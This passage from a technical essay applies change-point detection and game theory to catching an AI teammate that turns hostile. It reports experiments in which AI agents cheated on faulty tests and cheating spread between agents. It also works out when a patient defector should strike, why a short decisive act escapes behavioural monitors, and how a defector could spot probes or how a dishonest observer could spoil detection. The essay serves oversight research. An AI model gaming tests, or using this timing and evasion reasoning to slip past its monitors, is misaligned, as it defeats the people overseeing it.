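Visible triggers make detection faster when they are rare. Moustakides's extended CUSUM lets the running sum go below zero and resets it only at a trigger, since no change can begin between triggers. For a continuous signal with the same $D$ as the running example, 0.311 per step, and $\gamma = 20{,}000$, Moustakides's formulas give a worst-case mean delay of about 25 steps for ordinary CUSUM. The extended rule takes about 21 steps if triggers come every 20 steps on average, and 17 if they come every 100. The observer has to know every possible trigger, because a defection at any other time may start from a sum far below zero, the same weakness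 as adding up scores without a floor.

### A game against nature

Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, proved that CUSUM is optimal by finding a random way of generating the change point to which CUSUM is the best response. Yakir (1997), in *A note on optimal detection of a change in distribution*, described the result as a game in which nature sees each observation and times the change to make detection as hard as possible, while the statistician chooses a stopping rule. CUSUM is the statistician's minimax rule, meaning that it has the best worst-case result. Beibel (1996), in *A note on Ritov's Bayes approach to the minimax property*, extended the construction to continuous signals.

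Moustakides's related proof for the extended rule shows the best times for nature to make the change. The proof assigns weight only to changes that occur when the running sum has just reached a new low and the detector's statistic is zero.

In the running example, this kind of timing gains a defector only a few steps. With a threshold of 5.45, the mean delay is about 14 steps if the defector starts when $W_n$ is zero, and about 8 if it starts right after two slips in a row, when $W_n$ is 2.77.

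Nature's payoff in this game depends only on detection delay. But a defector has a goal, and it can achieve far more on some occasions than on others.

### Waiting for higher stakes

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked when a government should use a hidden resource, such as a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon. Using it risks revealing it, and a more important occasion may come later. Axelrod assumed that the stakes vary from one occasion to the next and that the government can't influence them. The best policy is then to use the resource whenever the stakes reach a certain threshold and hold it back otherwise.

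Setting the threshold too high also reduces the payoff. In Axelrod's example of a dice game where waiting costs money, a player wins 7 dollars on average by accepting any roll and 8.25 dollars by waiting for a three or more, but loses 3 dollars by holding out for a six.

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to secret ways into an opponent's computers. They describe a resource by two probabilities:

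- **Stealth** ($S$) is the chance that the resource still works on the next occasion if its owner uses it now.
- **Persistence** ($P$) is the chance that it still works on the next occasion if its owner doesn't use it now.

For a defecting teammate, the resource is the team's trust and the access that comes with it. Let $q$ be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold on a given occasion, $G$ the average stakes when they do, and $w$ a discount factor for gains that come one occasion later. The value of the resource, $V$, satisfies

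$$V = q\,(G + wSV) + (1-q)\,wPV.$$

The first term covers occasions when the owner uses the resource, gains $G$ and may still have it afterwards. The second covers occasions when the owner waits. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{qG}{1 - wP + q\,w\,(P - S)}.$$

The best threshold is the one with the highest $V$.

If a defection ends all trust ($S = 0$), the defector doesn't discount the future ($w = 1$), and the stakes on each occasion are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, the formula becomes $V = qG/(1 - (1-q)P)$.

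| Threshold | Chance that an occasion qualifies | Average stakes when it does | Value, $P = 0.90$ | Value, $P = 0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 3.92 | 3.98 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 4.29 | 4.46 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 4.55 | 4.90 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | **4.58** | 5.29 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 4.00 | **5.45** |

The defector should strike only when the current stakes exceed $PV$, the value of waiting. When trust survives each wait with probability 0.90, $PV$ is about 4.1, so the best threshold is 5. When the probability is 0.98, $PV$ is about 5.3, so the best threshold is 6. A defector that hides its objective better therefore behaves loyally for longer and strikes when more is at stake. In this example, the strike comes on average at occasion 2.5 when the probability is 0.90 and at occasion 5.5 when it is 0.98.

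The detector's false alarms also affect persistence. Suppose an occasion comes every 20 steps and any alarm ends the teammate's access. If the mean time to false alarm is 200 steps, a defector that waits keeps its access until the next occasion with probability of about 0.90, the same as a loyal teammate. If the mean is 1,000 steps, the probability is 0.98. Rarer false alarms protect loyal teammates, but they also let a defector wait for the highest stakes.

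Concealing the harmful act has the opposite effect to concealing the objective. If the defector can commit one harmful act undetected and try again, it has less reason to save its trust for a better occasion. For the same six stakes, with $P = 0.8$ and $w = 0.9$, Axelrod and Iliev calculate that the best threshold is 3 when stealth is 0.4 but 1 when stealth is 0.7, which means the attacker should strike on every occasion. An observer might therefore expect a teammate whose thefts are hard to notice to steal small amounts often, and one planning an obvious harmful act to keep a clean record for a long time first.

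The best time to switch also depends on how much the stakes vary. If they are always the same, waiting gains nothing, so the defector should switch at once. If the six stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the single-use defector should already wait for the highest at a persistence of 0.90.

A known end to the task lowers the threshold, because trust is worth nothing to the defector once the task is over. With $P = 0.90$ and the original stakes, the defector should accept a 4 when only four occasions remain, including the current one, and should accept anything on the last one.

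Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see at low or moderate stakes, since an attacker may be saving its resource for higher stakes. Axelrod had made a similar point about national leaders, who may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

### How much a good record proves

Axelrod's models leave out the observer's beliefs. Sobel (1985) includes them in *A Theory of Credibility*, which models how an observer decides whether to trust an agent whose motives are uncertain. The agent may be a friend or an enemy, and the observer can learn which only from its actions. An enemy has reason to act as a friend at first, because a reputation for reliability brings better opportunities later. It does so until it can gain more by exploiting the observer's trust than by keeping it, and the betrayal then destroys that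 trust.

This behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. A simplified example with two jobs shows why. If the agent does a job well, the team gains the job's value, and if the agent betrays the team, the team loses that value and the agent gains it. A friendly agent always does the job well. An enemy agent gains nothing from honest work, and nobody trusts it again after a betrayal. The team delegates a job only if honest work is at least as likely as betrayal.

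| Team's initial belief that the agent is a friend | Which job is worth more | What an enemy does on the first job | Belief after a good first job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | The first | Betrays | 100% |
| 60% | The second | Works honestly | 60% |
| 30% | The second | Works honestly 43% of the time | 50% |

In the second row, the enemy does the first job exactly as a friend would, so the team learns nothing from a good result. In the third row, the enemy does the first job honestly only some of the time and otherwise betrays. If it were always honest on that job, the team's belief that the agent is a friend would stay at 30% and the team would refuse to delegate the second job, so the enemy would do better to betray on the first. If it always betrayed on the first job, a good result would prove the agent was a friend, so the enemy would gain by working honestly. Because the enemy mixes the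 two, a good result raises the team's belief to 50%. The team then delegates the second job just often enough to leave the enemy indifferent between betraying on the first job and waiting.

By this reasoning, good behaviour is evidence of loyalty only to the extent that a hostile agent would have behaved differently. If an agent expects a much better opportunity to defect later, a thousand routine steps may be almost no evidence of its loyalty. Refusing even one tempting opportunity can be strong evidence. The fixed-goal observer became so sure of loyalty after 200 cooperative steps only because it assumed that a hostile agent would have deviated on 40% of them. A patient hostile agent would have deviated no more often than a loyal one, so those steps should not have changed the odds.

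In *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy who may have found a way to observe a target's actions. The spy gains by acting on what it learns, but doing so reveals that it is listening. The target can act misleadingly to confuse a listener, which lowers its own payoff by $c$. In equilibrium, a listening spy chooses at random in each round whether to act or to appear ignorant. Each round without action makes the target less suspicious and more open, which gives the spy more reason to act.

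A quiet round is some evidence here that no spy is listening, because a listening spy might have acted in it. A quiet round lowers the target's suspicion from $p$ to below $(p - c)/(1 - c)$. With $c = 0.1$ and an initial suspicion of 50%, suspicion falls below about 44% after one quiet round and below 6% after six. Once suspicion is no higher than $c$, the target stops misleading and a listening spy acts for certain. In this example, a target who relaxes after six quiet rounds does so just when a listening spy would act.

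The model assumes that any bold action exposes the spy completely. Bils and colleagues point out that this is often false, giving the cracking of the Enigma code as an example. A spy whose actions had innocent explanations could presumably exploit its source for longer.

### Switches that nobody planned

All of these models describe an agent that plans ahead. An agent that considers only its next step has no reason to build trust first, and may defect as soon as hostile behaviour seems better. Its change point would depend on its current situation, but not on whether a later occasion would be better.

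An agent that does plan may not know the stakes. Axelrod and Iliev assume that the agent knows the current stakes and how likely each level of stakes is in future. They describe how China apparently misjudged the stakes in 2010, when it halted its exports of rare-earth materials during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources, and China could no longer use the same threat. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, China should have waited for a more important dispute. A language-model agent may know even less about its future opportunities, so it could defect early over something minor.

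The threshold rule also depends on the stakes being unpredictable. Axelrod notes that in a broader class of models, where present events affect later ones, the best policy need not be a threshold. If a teammate knows that it will receive deployment rights at step 180, it can wait until then to defect.

Other agents can also cause an agent to switch. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

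In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked any code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from a sentence explaining how acceptance worked, since 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading only that sentence. Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% in the older gpt-4.1. The effect did not appear in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

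Cheats influenced agents even after being caught. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. The record may have partly made cheating seem permitted and partly shown agents how to pass an impossible test.

These agents broke a rule to get their work accepted, which is different from turning against their team. Most of the comparisons were between separate groups of agents, so they don't show one agent switching halfway through a task. One experiment came closer by giving agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had already seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had also come with an empty record.

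### Change points that come together

If one agent's defection can prompt others, the team's change points are correlated. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' code without any "accepted" labels, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the task.

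The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread through a shared library. One agent found a way to redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to the library automatically, and other agents came across the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques.

Agents' change points can also be correlated without the agents influencing each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that, in one incident, agents were unlikely to find the message board that spread the cheating unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's planted records largely avoid this problem, because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat. An observer would see correlated change points whether or not the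 agents had influenced each other.

A whole team is far more likely to defect when its members' defections are correlated. Suppose each of five teammates has a 1% chance of defecting during a task. If their defections are independent, the chance that all five defect is one in ten billion. If each of the other four follows the first defector with probability 0.94, the chance is about 4%. Even if that probability is only 0.1, all five are roughly 50,000 times as likely to defect as they would be independently. A team that relies on its members to check one another's work is therefore less protected than their individual reliability suggests.

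The observer can also use the correlation. It can see a confirmed defection, which may trigger any teammate that also saw it to defect. If the observer thinks that one in ten of those teammates will follow, it should raise its probability that each has turned hostile to 10%. In the running example, it then takes about 7 defecting steps to reach even odds, compared with about 20 when $\rho = 0.001$ and there has been no confirmed defection.

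If all five teammates switched together, a single CUSUM of their summed scores would gather evidence five times as fast. With $\gamma = 20{,}000$, the finer formulas give a delay of about 6 steps instead of 24. But if only one defected, the four loyal teammates would lower the sum by more than the defector raised it, for a net fall of about 0.59 per step. The observer therefore also needs a separate CUSUM for each teammate, and all the thresholds must be higher to keep the same overall rate of false alarms.

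## Why a late, decisive defection can escape a behavioural detector

A defector that has waited for high stakes may then need only a few steps. It might send one payment, publish a password or delete the only copy of a team's records. Each of these is a decisive act, meaning an action or short run of actions that does most of the harm and nobody can undo. CUSUM and similar rules accumulate evidence over many steps, so a decisive act may be over before they have enough to raise an alarm.

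### An upper limit on timely detection

The argument that a detector will usually miss such an act has four premises:

1. A behavioural detector learns only from the teammate's actions.
2. Until it switches, a future defector acts just as an honest teammate would.
3. The harm is complete within $m$ steps of the switch.
4. False alarms must stay rare.

If the first two hold, the record before the switch gives no sign that it is coming, so only the $m$ actions after it can distinguish a defector from a loyal teammate. Those actions provide limited evidence, and an observer who must avoid false alarms can't act on weak evidence. The chance of a timely alarm therefore has an upper limit, whatever rule the observer uses.

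The limit takes only a few lines to prove. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a loyal teammate triggers an alarm within the window, given no earlier alarm, and let $\Lambda$ be the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of the $m$ actions. Choose any number $c$ and divide the records that trigger a timely alarm into two groups:

- **Records with $\Lambda \le c$.** Each is at most $e^c$ times as probable under defection as under loyalty. Together they have a probability of at most $e^c\alpha$ under defection.
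- **Records with $\Lambda > c$.** Their total probability is at most the chance that a defector produces such strong evidence at all.

Adding the two gives

$$P_\nu(\text{alarm within } m \text{ steps}) \;\le\; e^{c}\alpha + P_\nu(\Lambda > c).$$

Lai's proof about average delay compares records in the same way, but this inequality holds for every $\alpha$ and $m$, not just in the limit. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) call it the strong converse lemma in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*. *A strong converse bound for multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) states it for tests that use random choices, and *Asymptotics of Sequential Composite Hypothesis Testing under Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) states it for tests that can stop early. An observer therefore can't avoid the bound by making random choices or stopping early.

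In the running example, a single action is at most 4 times as probable under defection as under loyalty. For a one-step act, setting $c = \log 4$ makes the last term zero, so the chance of detection is at most $4\alpha$. An observer who accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm at that step catches at most 4% of defectors. For a three-step act, the likelihood ratio is at most $4^3 = 64$, so the chance of detection is at most $64\alpha$.

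An observer who doesn't know when the act will come has to spread the permitted risk of a false alarm over the whole task. The table is based on a total risk of 1%, spread evenly over 200 steps.

| Steps until the harm is complete | Chance of a false alarm in that window | Upper limit on timely detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.025% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 21% |
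| 20 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 99% |

These figures use a tighter version of the inequality, also from Liu and colleagues, which accounts for how far the likelihood ratio exceeds $e^c$ as well as how often. An observer who knew when the window began could reach these limits with the same chance of a false alarm during the window, but one who has to watch every step does worse.

CUSUM does particularly badly in short windows. With a threshold of 5.45, it needs four unexpected actions to get from zero to an alarm, so it can't catch a three-step act that begins when the sum is zero. It needs seven with a threshold of 8.4, which gives a false alarm risk of about 1% per task.

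*A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence* (2026) considers a permitted false alarm probability that falls like $e^{-mr}$ as windows get longer. The chance of a miss tends to one if $r$ is above $D$, while some test makes it tend to zero if $r$ is below $D$. In the table, $r$ equals $D$ at about 22 steps.

### Where the premises can fail

The first premise is true by definition, although an observer may have other sources of information, which the next section covers. The other three can be challenged.

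**Preparation may be detectable.** A teammate that plans to steal data may first have to find out where the data is. Suppose it prepares for 120 steps, during which it takes the expected action with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9. A test with a 0.6% chance of a false alarm over those steps can catch at most 22% of such defectors before they act. Preparation that changed the teammate's behaviour more would be easier to detect, but a teammate that already has the access it needs may not have to prepare.

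**The stakes may be visible beforehand.** An observer who can't see the teammate's objective may still see when the teammate could do serious harm. The observer can then accept more false alarms at those moments and fewer elsewhere. If a task has five dangerous moments of three steps each, the observer can allow a 0.2% risk of a false alarm at each, which raises the limit on detection from 1% to 7.5%. With only one such moment, the limit is 16%. Even then, the observer would miss most defectors and have no protection at any dangerous moment it failed to recognise.

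If an honest agent would never take the harmful action, the likelihood ratio is infinite and the inequality imposes no limit. The observer can raise the alarm as soon as the action occurs, with no risk of a false alarm. But if that one action does all the harm, the alarm comes too late. A one-step act is therefore hard to stop, because it either resembles ordinary work and provides little evidence, or provides clear evidence only when the harm occurs.

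A detector can catch a longer act before it is complete. Suppose a teammate steals a database by packing it into an archive, connecting to an outside server and sending the file. If loyal teammates almost never make such a connection, the detector raises the alarm when the teammate connects, before any data leaves.

**Some harm is reversible.** If the team keeps deleted files for 20 steps after a three-step deletion, an alarm during those 20 steps can still let it restore them. But the extra time adds evidence only if the defector keeps behaving differently. If it returns to ordinary work, its later actions fit loyalty better than defection and lower the sum. The observer then has to notice the damage itself, such as the missing files.

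*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) distinguishes changes that are still worth detecting after they end from changes for which a late alarm counts as a complete miss. Reversible deletions belong to the first kind and irreversible payments to the second.

### Detection and prevention

An alarm prevents harm only if it comes early enough for someone to intervene. The limits in the table are generous because they include alarms raised on the last action of the act. If the observer sees each action only after it has taken effect, an alarm on the last action comes too late. A three-step act then leaves two useful observations, so the limit falls from $64\alpha$ to $16\alpha$, and a one-step act leaves no useful observations.

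The time needed to respond shortens the window further. If a person takes 10 steps to read an alarm and stop the teammate, only an alarm in the first 10 steps of a 20-step act comes in time, and the limit on preventing the harm drops from 63% to 21%.

A detector can detect every defection without preventing any harm. For example, one that flags every unauthorised payment just after it goes through has no misses, no false alarms and zero delay, but the money has already been sent. Its alarms are still useful for removing the agent, investigating what happened and protecting later tasks.

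Prevention can also work without detection. A teammate that lacks permission to make payments can't make one, whether or not anybody suspects it.

### Why average delay is the wrong measure

An alarm 10 steps after the switch scores better on average delay than one after 100 steps, even if the harm was complete after three. Suppose one detector always takes 10 steps to raise an alarm, while another takes one step half the time and 99 steps otherwise. The first has the lower average delay, 10 steps compared with 50, but only the second ever raises the alarm before a three-step act is complete, which it does half the time.

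The average delay can also mislead when a defector returns to normal behaviour. If CUSUM with a threshold of 5.45 misses a three-step act, its next alarm will be false and will come about 2,000 steps later on average. Such misses account for most of the average delay. *Sampling Constrained Asynchronous Communication* (2015) avoids this problem by measuring the delay that a detector almost never exceeds. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) argues that the classical criteria have little meaning for temporary changes.

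The alternative is to maximise the probability of an alarm inside the detection window. In its worst-case form, the observer looks for the rule with the highest value of

$$\inf_{\nu}\; P_\nu(\nu \le \tau < \nu + m \mid \tau \ge \nu)$$

among rules with a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$. An alarm on any of the $m$ steps counts equally, and a later one counts for nothing.

Average delay remains a sensible measure when harm builds up steadily, because each step saved then prevents some of it.

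### Rules for one step and for a fixed window

Shewhart's test is the best rule for a window of one step. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (Moustakides, 2014) proves this under versions of Shiryaev's, Lorden's and Pollak's criteria that use the probability of immediate detection instead of average delay. In the running example, if the test randomly ignores enough unexpected actions to give $\gamma = 1{,}000$, it catches a switch immediately only 0.4% of the time, exactly the $4\alpha$ limit.

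Moustakides also solved the one-step problem for steps that differ in how much they reveal. The best rule gives each step its own threshold, so that a switch has the same chance of immediate detection at every step. Otherwise, a defector could switch at the step where detection is least likely. Keeping the chance equal means more false alarms on uninformative steps.

For longer windows, a natural choice is the finite moving average. It adds up the scores of the last $m$ actions and raises the alarm when

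$$\sum_{i=n-m+1}^{n} \ell(X_i) \ge h.$$

Older actions drop out completely, so a long loyal record can't offset recent evidence. In the running example, the rule amounts to counting the unexpected actions among the last $m$. The three-in-a-row rule from the first section is a finite moving average with $m = 3$ and the highest possible threshold.

Egea-Roca and colleagues proved simple guarantees for this rule. Let $S_m$ be the sum of $m$ scores. Then

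$$P(\text{false alarm within } T \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \bigl[P_\infty(S_m < h)\bigr]^T, \qquad P(\text{miss}) \le P_1(S_m < h),$$

where $P_\infty$ refers to $m$ loyal actions and $P_1$ to $m$ defecting ones. The guarantee on misses holds because, $m$ steps after the switch, the sum covers exactly those $m$ steps. For the three-in-a-row rule, the bound on the false alarm risk over 200 steps is 18%, close to the actual figure of 16%. The bound on misses is 94%.

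In tests on distorted satellite signals, a warning had to arrive within six seconds. In a million simulated runs for each of three signal measurements, the finite moving average missed fewer distortions than CUSUM or Shewhart's rule at the same false alarm risk. The researchers did not prove that the finite moving average is the best possible rule in general.

The observer still has to choose the window length. Watson, Septier and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* that the rule seems sensitive to a mismatch between its window and the length of the change. A rule that raises an alarm only after 16 unexpected actions in the last 50 would almost never detect a three-step act. An observer who doesn't know how long the act will last may need several windows, with the permitted false alarms divided among them.

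In *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*, Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021) found the best worst-case rule for a window of random length that has the same chance, $\kappa$, of closing after each step. The rule is CUSUM with $|\log(1-\kappa)|$ subtracted from every score. With an average window of 10 steps, an unexpected action in the running example would score 1.28 instead of 1.39, and an expected one −0.51 instead of −0.41. The subtraction favours evidence that builds up quickly, because slower evidence may arrive after the window has closed.

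The test of the rule used noisy data whose mean rises from 0 to 1.2, which gives a $D$ of 0.72 per step, more than twice the value in the running example. The chance of a false alarm in any 20 steps was 0.1%.

| Average window | Modified CUSUM | Finite moving average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 56% detected | 47% detected |
| 10 steps | 35% detected | 31% detected |
| 5 steps | 15% detected | 14% detected |

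Shortening the window reduced detection far more than choosing the weaker rule did. When Tartakovsky and colleagues used windows of a known, fixed length instead, the finite moving average did better than the modified CUSUM.

### The best rule for several steps

In September 2026, a new result covered fixed windows of any length. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, use a shortened Shiryaev–Roberts sum that includes only switches from the last $m$ steps:

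$$R_n^{(m)} = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\; \prod_{i=n-k+1}^{n} L(X_i).$$

The sum includes the likelihood ratios for all of these switches, because an alarm now would be timely for any of them, and leaves out earlier switches, for which it would be too late.

They then consider a switch at a randomly chosen step among those at which the detector is still running. For any stopping rule $\tau$, the average chance of a timely alarm is exactly

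$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\infty\bigl[R_\tau^{(m)}\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]},$$

the mean value of the sum at a false alarm divided by the mean time to one.

In the running example, with $m = 3$, the sum in this formula can't exceed $4 + 16 + 64 = 84$, so no rule can have an average chance above $84/\gamma$ of catching a three-step act. The three-in-a-row rule always raises the alarm when the sum is exactly 84. With its mean time to false alarm of 1,110 steps, it catches 7.6% of three-step acts on average, and no rule with the same or a longer mean can do better. At $\gamma = 20{,}000$, the limit is 0.42%, less than half the 1% in the earlier table.

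In general, the best rule compares $R_n^{(m)}$ with a threshold that depends on the last $m-1$ actions, because recent evidence also makes waiting for one more action more valuable. For a two-step window, the more suspicious the previous action was, the less evidence the current one must provide. The observer can easily update the sum but must calculate the thresholds in advance for every combination of recent likelihood ratios. Tajer and Heydari consider the exact calculation practical for windows of two or perhaps three steps. A constant threshold is simpler, and its chance of success approaches one as $\gamma$ grows if the window stays longer than $\log\gamma/D$ by a fixed proportion.

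Their simulations with a two-step window also show how CUSUM can fail. In one model, a single observation was at most 5 times as probable after the change as before it, so CUSUM starting from zero could reach at most $2\log 5 \approx 3.2$ within the window. With a higher threshold, it could not catch an early change in time.

In another model, the mean of noisy data rose from 0 to 1, and a single observation could provide unlimited evidence. When the mean time to false alarm was near 100, the new rule detected 19% of changes in its worst case, compared with 18% for Shewhart's rule, 10% for CUSUM and 2% for Shiryaev–Roberts. When it was near 20, the detection rates of the new rule, Shewhart's rule and CUSUM were within about two percentage points of one another.

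The exact result requires independent observations with known distributions. It also averages over possible switch times, so it suits a random change better than a defector that chooses when to switch. For example, the three-in-a-row rule catches 7.6% of three-step acts on average but only 6.4% of those that begin just after an expected action. An earlier conference version claimed exact worst-case optimality for windows longer than one step, but the new paper proves only an upper limit for them.

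### Three cases

Suppose a teammate cooperates for 199 steps of a 200-step task and does all the harm at step 200. If the observer knows that the last step is the dangerous one, the observer can allocate the entire 1% false alarm risk to that step. The chance of an alarm is then at most 4% if the act resembles ordinary work, while an unmistakable act is certain to raise one. In both cases, a detector that watches only completed actions can respond to the act only after the harm is done, so catching the defector in time requires inspecting the action before it takes effect.

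A teammate that sabotages a task slowly over 50 steps has to keep deviating, as the defector in the running example does. A finite moving average that raises the alarm at 16 unexpected actions in the last 50 has a false alarm risk of at most 0.35% over the task, and catches at least 90% of such defectors before they finish. CUSUM with a threshold of 8.4 catches at least 84%, but its average delay is about 24 steps, compared with roughly 37 for the moving average, so it stops more of the harm if each step does an equal share. With either detector, half of the damage may be done before the defector is caught.

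The saboteur can hide by doing less harm per step. If it takes the expected action with probability 0.85 instead of 0.6, no rule with the same false alarm risk can catch more than about 5% of such saboteurs within the 50 steps. But it then takes an average of only 2.5 more unexpected actions than a loyal teammate would, instead of 15 more.

With unlimited time, subtle sabotage can do more damage in total. Ramtin and colleagues measure the damage before detection as the delay multiplied by an increasing function of the divergence between loyal and hostile behaviour. If damage is instead proportional to the number of extra unexpected actions, then at $\gamma = 20{,}000$ the obvious saboteur takes about 7 of them on average before the alarm, while the subtle one takes about 18 over 361 steps.

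**A switch long before the act.** A teammate adopts a hostile objective at step 60, behaves exactly like a loyal one through step 179, and does harm from step 180 to step 182. As in the earlier example of a hidden change of objective, the 120 quiet steps provide no evidence, so the chance of an alarm during them is about 0.6% at $\gamma = 20{,}000$, the same as for a loyal teammate. The chance of detecting the three-step act itself is at most 1% if the false alarm risk is spread evenly, and at most 16% if all of it goes to those three steps.

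## What helps besides watching longer

The limits on timely detection apply when the observer only watches and every action takes effect immediately. A team can also make each step more revealing, which raises $D$; delay the harm, which lengthens the detection window $m$; or reduce the harm a defector can do.

### Probing

A step provides no evidence if a loyal and a hostile teammate would act the same way, so it helps to steer the task into states where they would act differently. Someone who suspects the delivery robot of leaving with a part could send it by a route where the workshop and the exit are in opposite directions. That route may be longer, though, and because most robots are loyal, the extra time would usually be spent checking a loyal one.

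*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* balances this cost against faster detection with two thresholds, $B < A$, on a detection statistic such as Shiryaev's or CUSUM's:

1. While the statistic is at or below $B$, the controller does whatever earns the most if nothing has changed.
2. Between $B$ and $A$, it probes, choosing in each state the action whose result has the largest KL divergence between the new and old models.
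3. Above $A$, it acts as if the change has happened.

In an earlier variant of the running example, the two objectives conflicted on only one step in five, and detection took about 93 steps at a 1% risk of a false alarm per task. Suppose the observer can arrange a conflict on every step, but the team loses half a step of work for each step spent probing. The table compares three policies at the same false alarm risk.

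| When the observer probes | Probing steps in a loyal 200-step task | Work lost | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | none | 93 steps |
| While CUSUM's sum is above zero | about 24 | 12 steps | about 33 steps |
| Always | 200 | 100 steps | 24 steps |

Probing only when a teammate looks suspicious gives most of the benefit with about an eighth of the probing, because a loyal teammate's sum is usually at zero and so rarely triggers a probe.

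The paper tested its strategy on a store that orders stock while the pattern of demand changes at an unknown time. When the store had room for 20 items, the average cost was 4,277 for a controller that knew the change point, 5,884 for one that never probed, and 5,238 for the two-threshold controller. Probing therefore removed about 40% of the extra cost of not knowing when demand changed, after accounting for the cost of the probes. It could raise the evidence per step from 3.24 to as much as 8.45. When the store had room for only 10 items, probing could raise the evidence only from 1.61 to 1.72, and the saving fell to 29%.

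*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) calls the policy that detects a change fastest the "best QCD policy", where QCD stands for quickest change detection. For the store, this policy is to keep the shelves full whatever the old and new patterns of demand, probably because sales don't show how many more items customers wanted once the store sells out. Keeping the shelves full costs more, so the most informative policy is usually not the most profitable. The observer doesn't need exact models to use this idea. Chen and colleagues let the controller learn from experience and run a CUSUM on its rewards.

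Both papers belong to controlled sensing, a field in which an observer chooses what to measure next based on the results so far. An observer who doesn't know the new objective can choose the probe that reveals the most in the worst case. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* proposes, but doesn't test, such a rule, which maximises the smallest divergence over all the changes considered possible.

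Customers don't change what they buy just because a store is testing them, but a defector may recognise a probe and behave loyally until it is over. $D$ is then zero on exactly the steps the observer chose to probe. Worse, an observer who still scores those steps as informative will count the good behaviour as evidence of loyalty.

Probes therefore work best when a defector can't distinguish them from real opportunities. Suppose nine out of ten chances to copy a customer database involve a fake one. A defector that takes its first chance has a 90% probability of exposing itself harmlessly, even if the theft takes only one step. This is far above the limit for passive watching, because copying a fake database does no harm. But someone has to build convincing fakes and keep them out of honest work, and one detail that gives them away can make all of them useless.

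### Several observers, some of them dishonest

More observers can also raise the evidence per step. Suppose three observers monitor a teammate, one watching its code, one its messages and one its network traffic, and each sees one independent action per step with the probabilities of the running example. A single CUSUM of their summed scores would detect a defection in about 9 steps at $\gamma = 20{,}000$, compared with 24 for one observer.

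This advantage disappears if one observer is dishonest. It could report an unexpected action at every step, adding 1.39 to the sum each time. When the teammate is loyal, the two honest observers together subtract only 0.45 per step on average, so the sum still rises by about 0.93 per step. To keep a mean time to false alarm of 20,000 steps, the team would need a threshold of about 18,700, and detecting a real defection would take more than 9,000 steps.

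Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, prove that a similar attack makes CUSUM's delay grow in proportion to $\gamma$ instead of $\log\gamma$, the rate in Lorden's law. ("Byzantine" describes components that may fail in any way, including by lying.) Their remedy is to give each observer its own CUSUM, ignore the first alarm and act on the second. A dishonest observer can raise the first alarm but can't trigger the second by itself. If it stays silent, the team has to wait for alarms from two honest observers.

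The delay again grows only with $\log\gamma$, whatever the dishonest observer does. If the dishonest observer stays silent in the example with three observers, the second alarm comes about 33 steps after the defection. A single observer known to be honest would raise the alarm sooner, but waiting for the second alarm doesn't require the team to know which observer to trust.

The guarantee requires at least three observers, at most one of them dishonest, and every honest observer must see the change. If up to $M$ observers may be dishonest, the team needs at least $2M+1$ observers and waits for $M+1$ alarms. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) allows some honest observers to see nothing unusual, as might happen if a teammate sabotages the code but sends normal messages. More than $M$ honest observers must still see the change.

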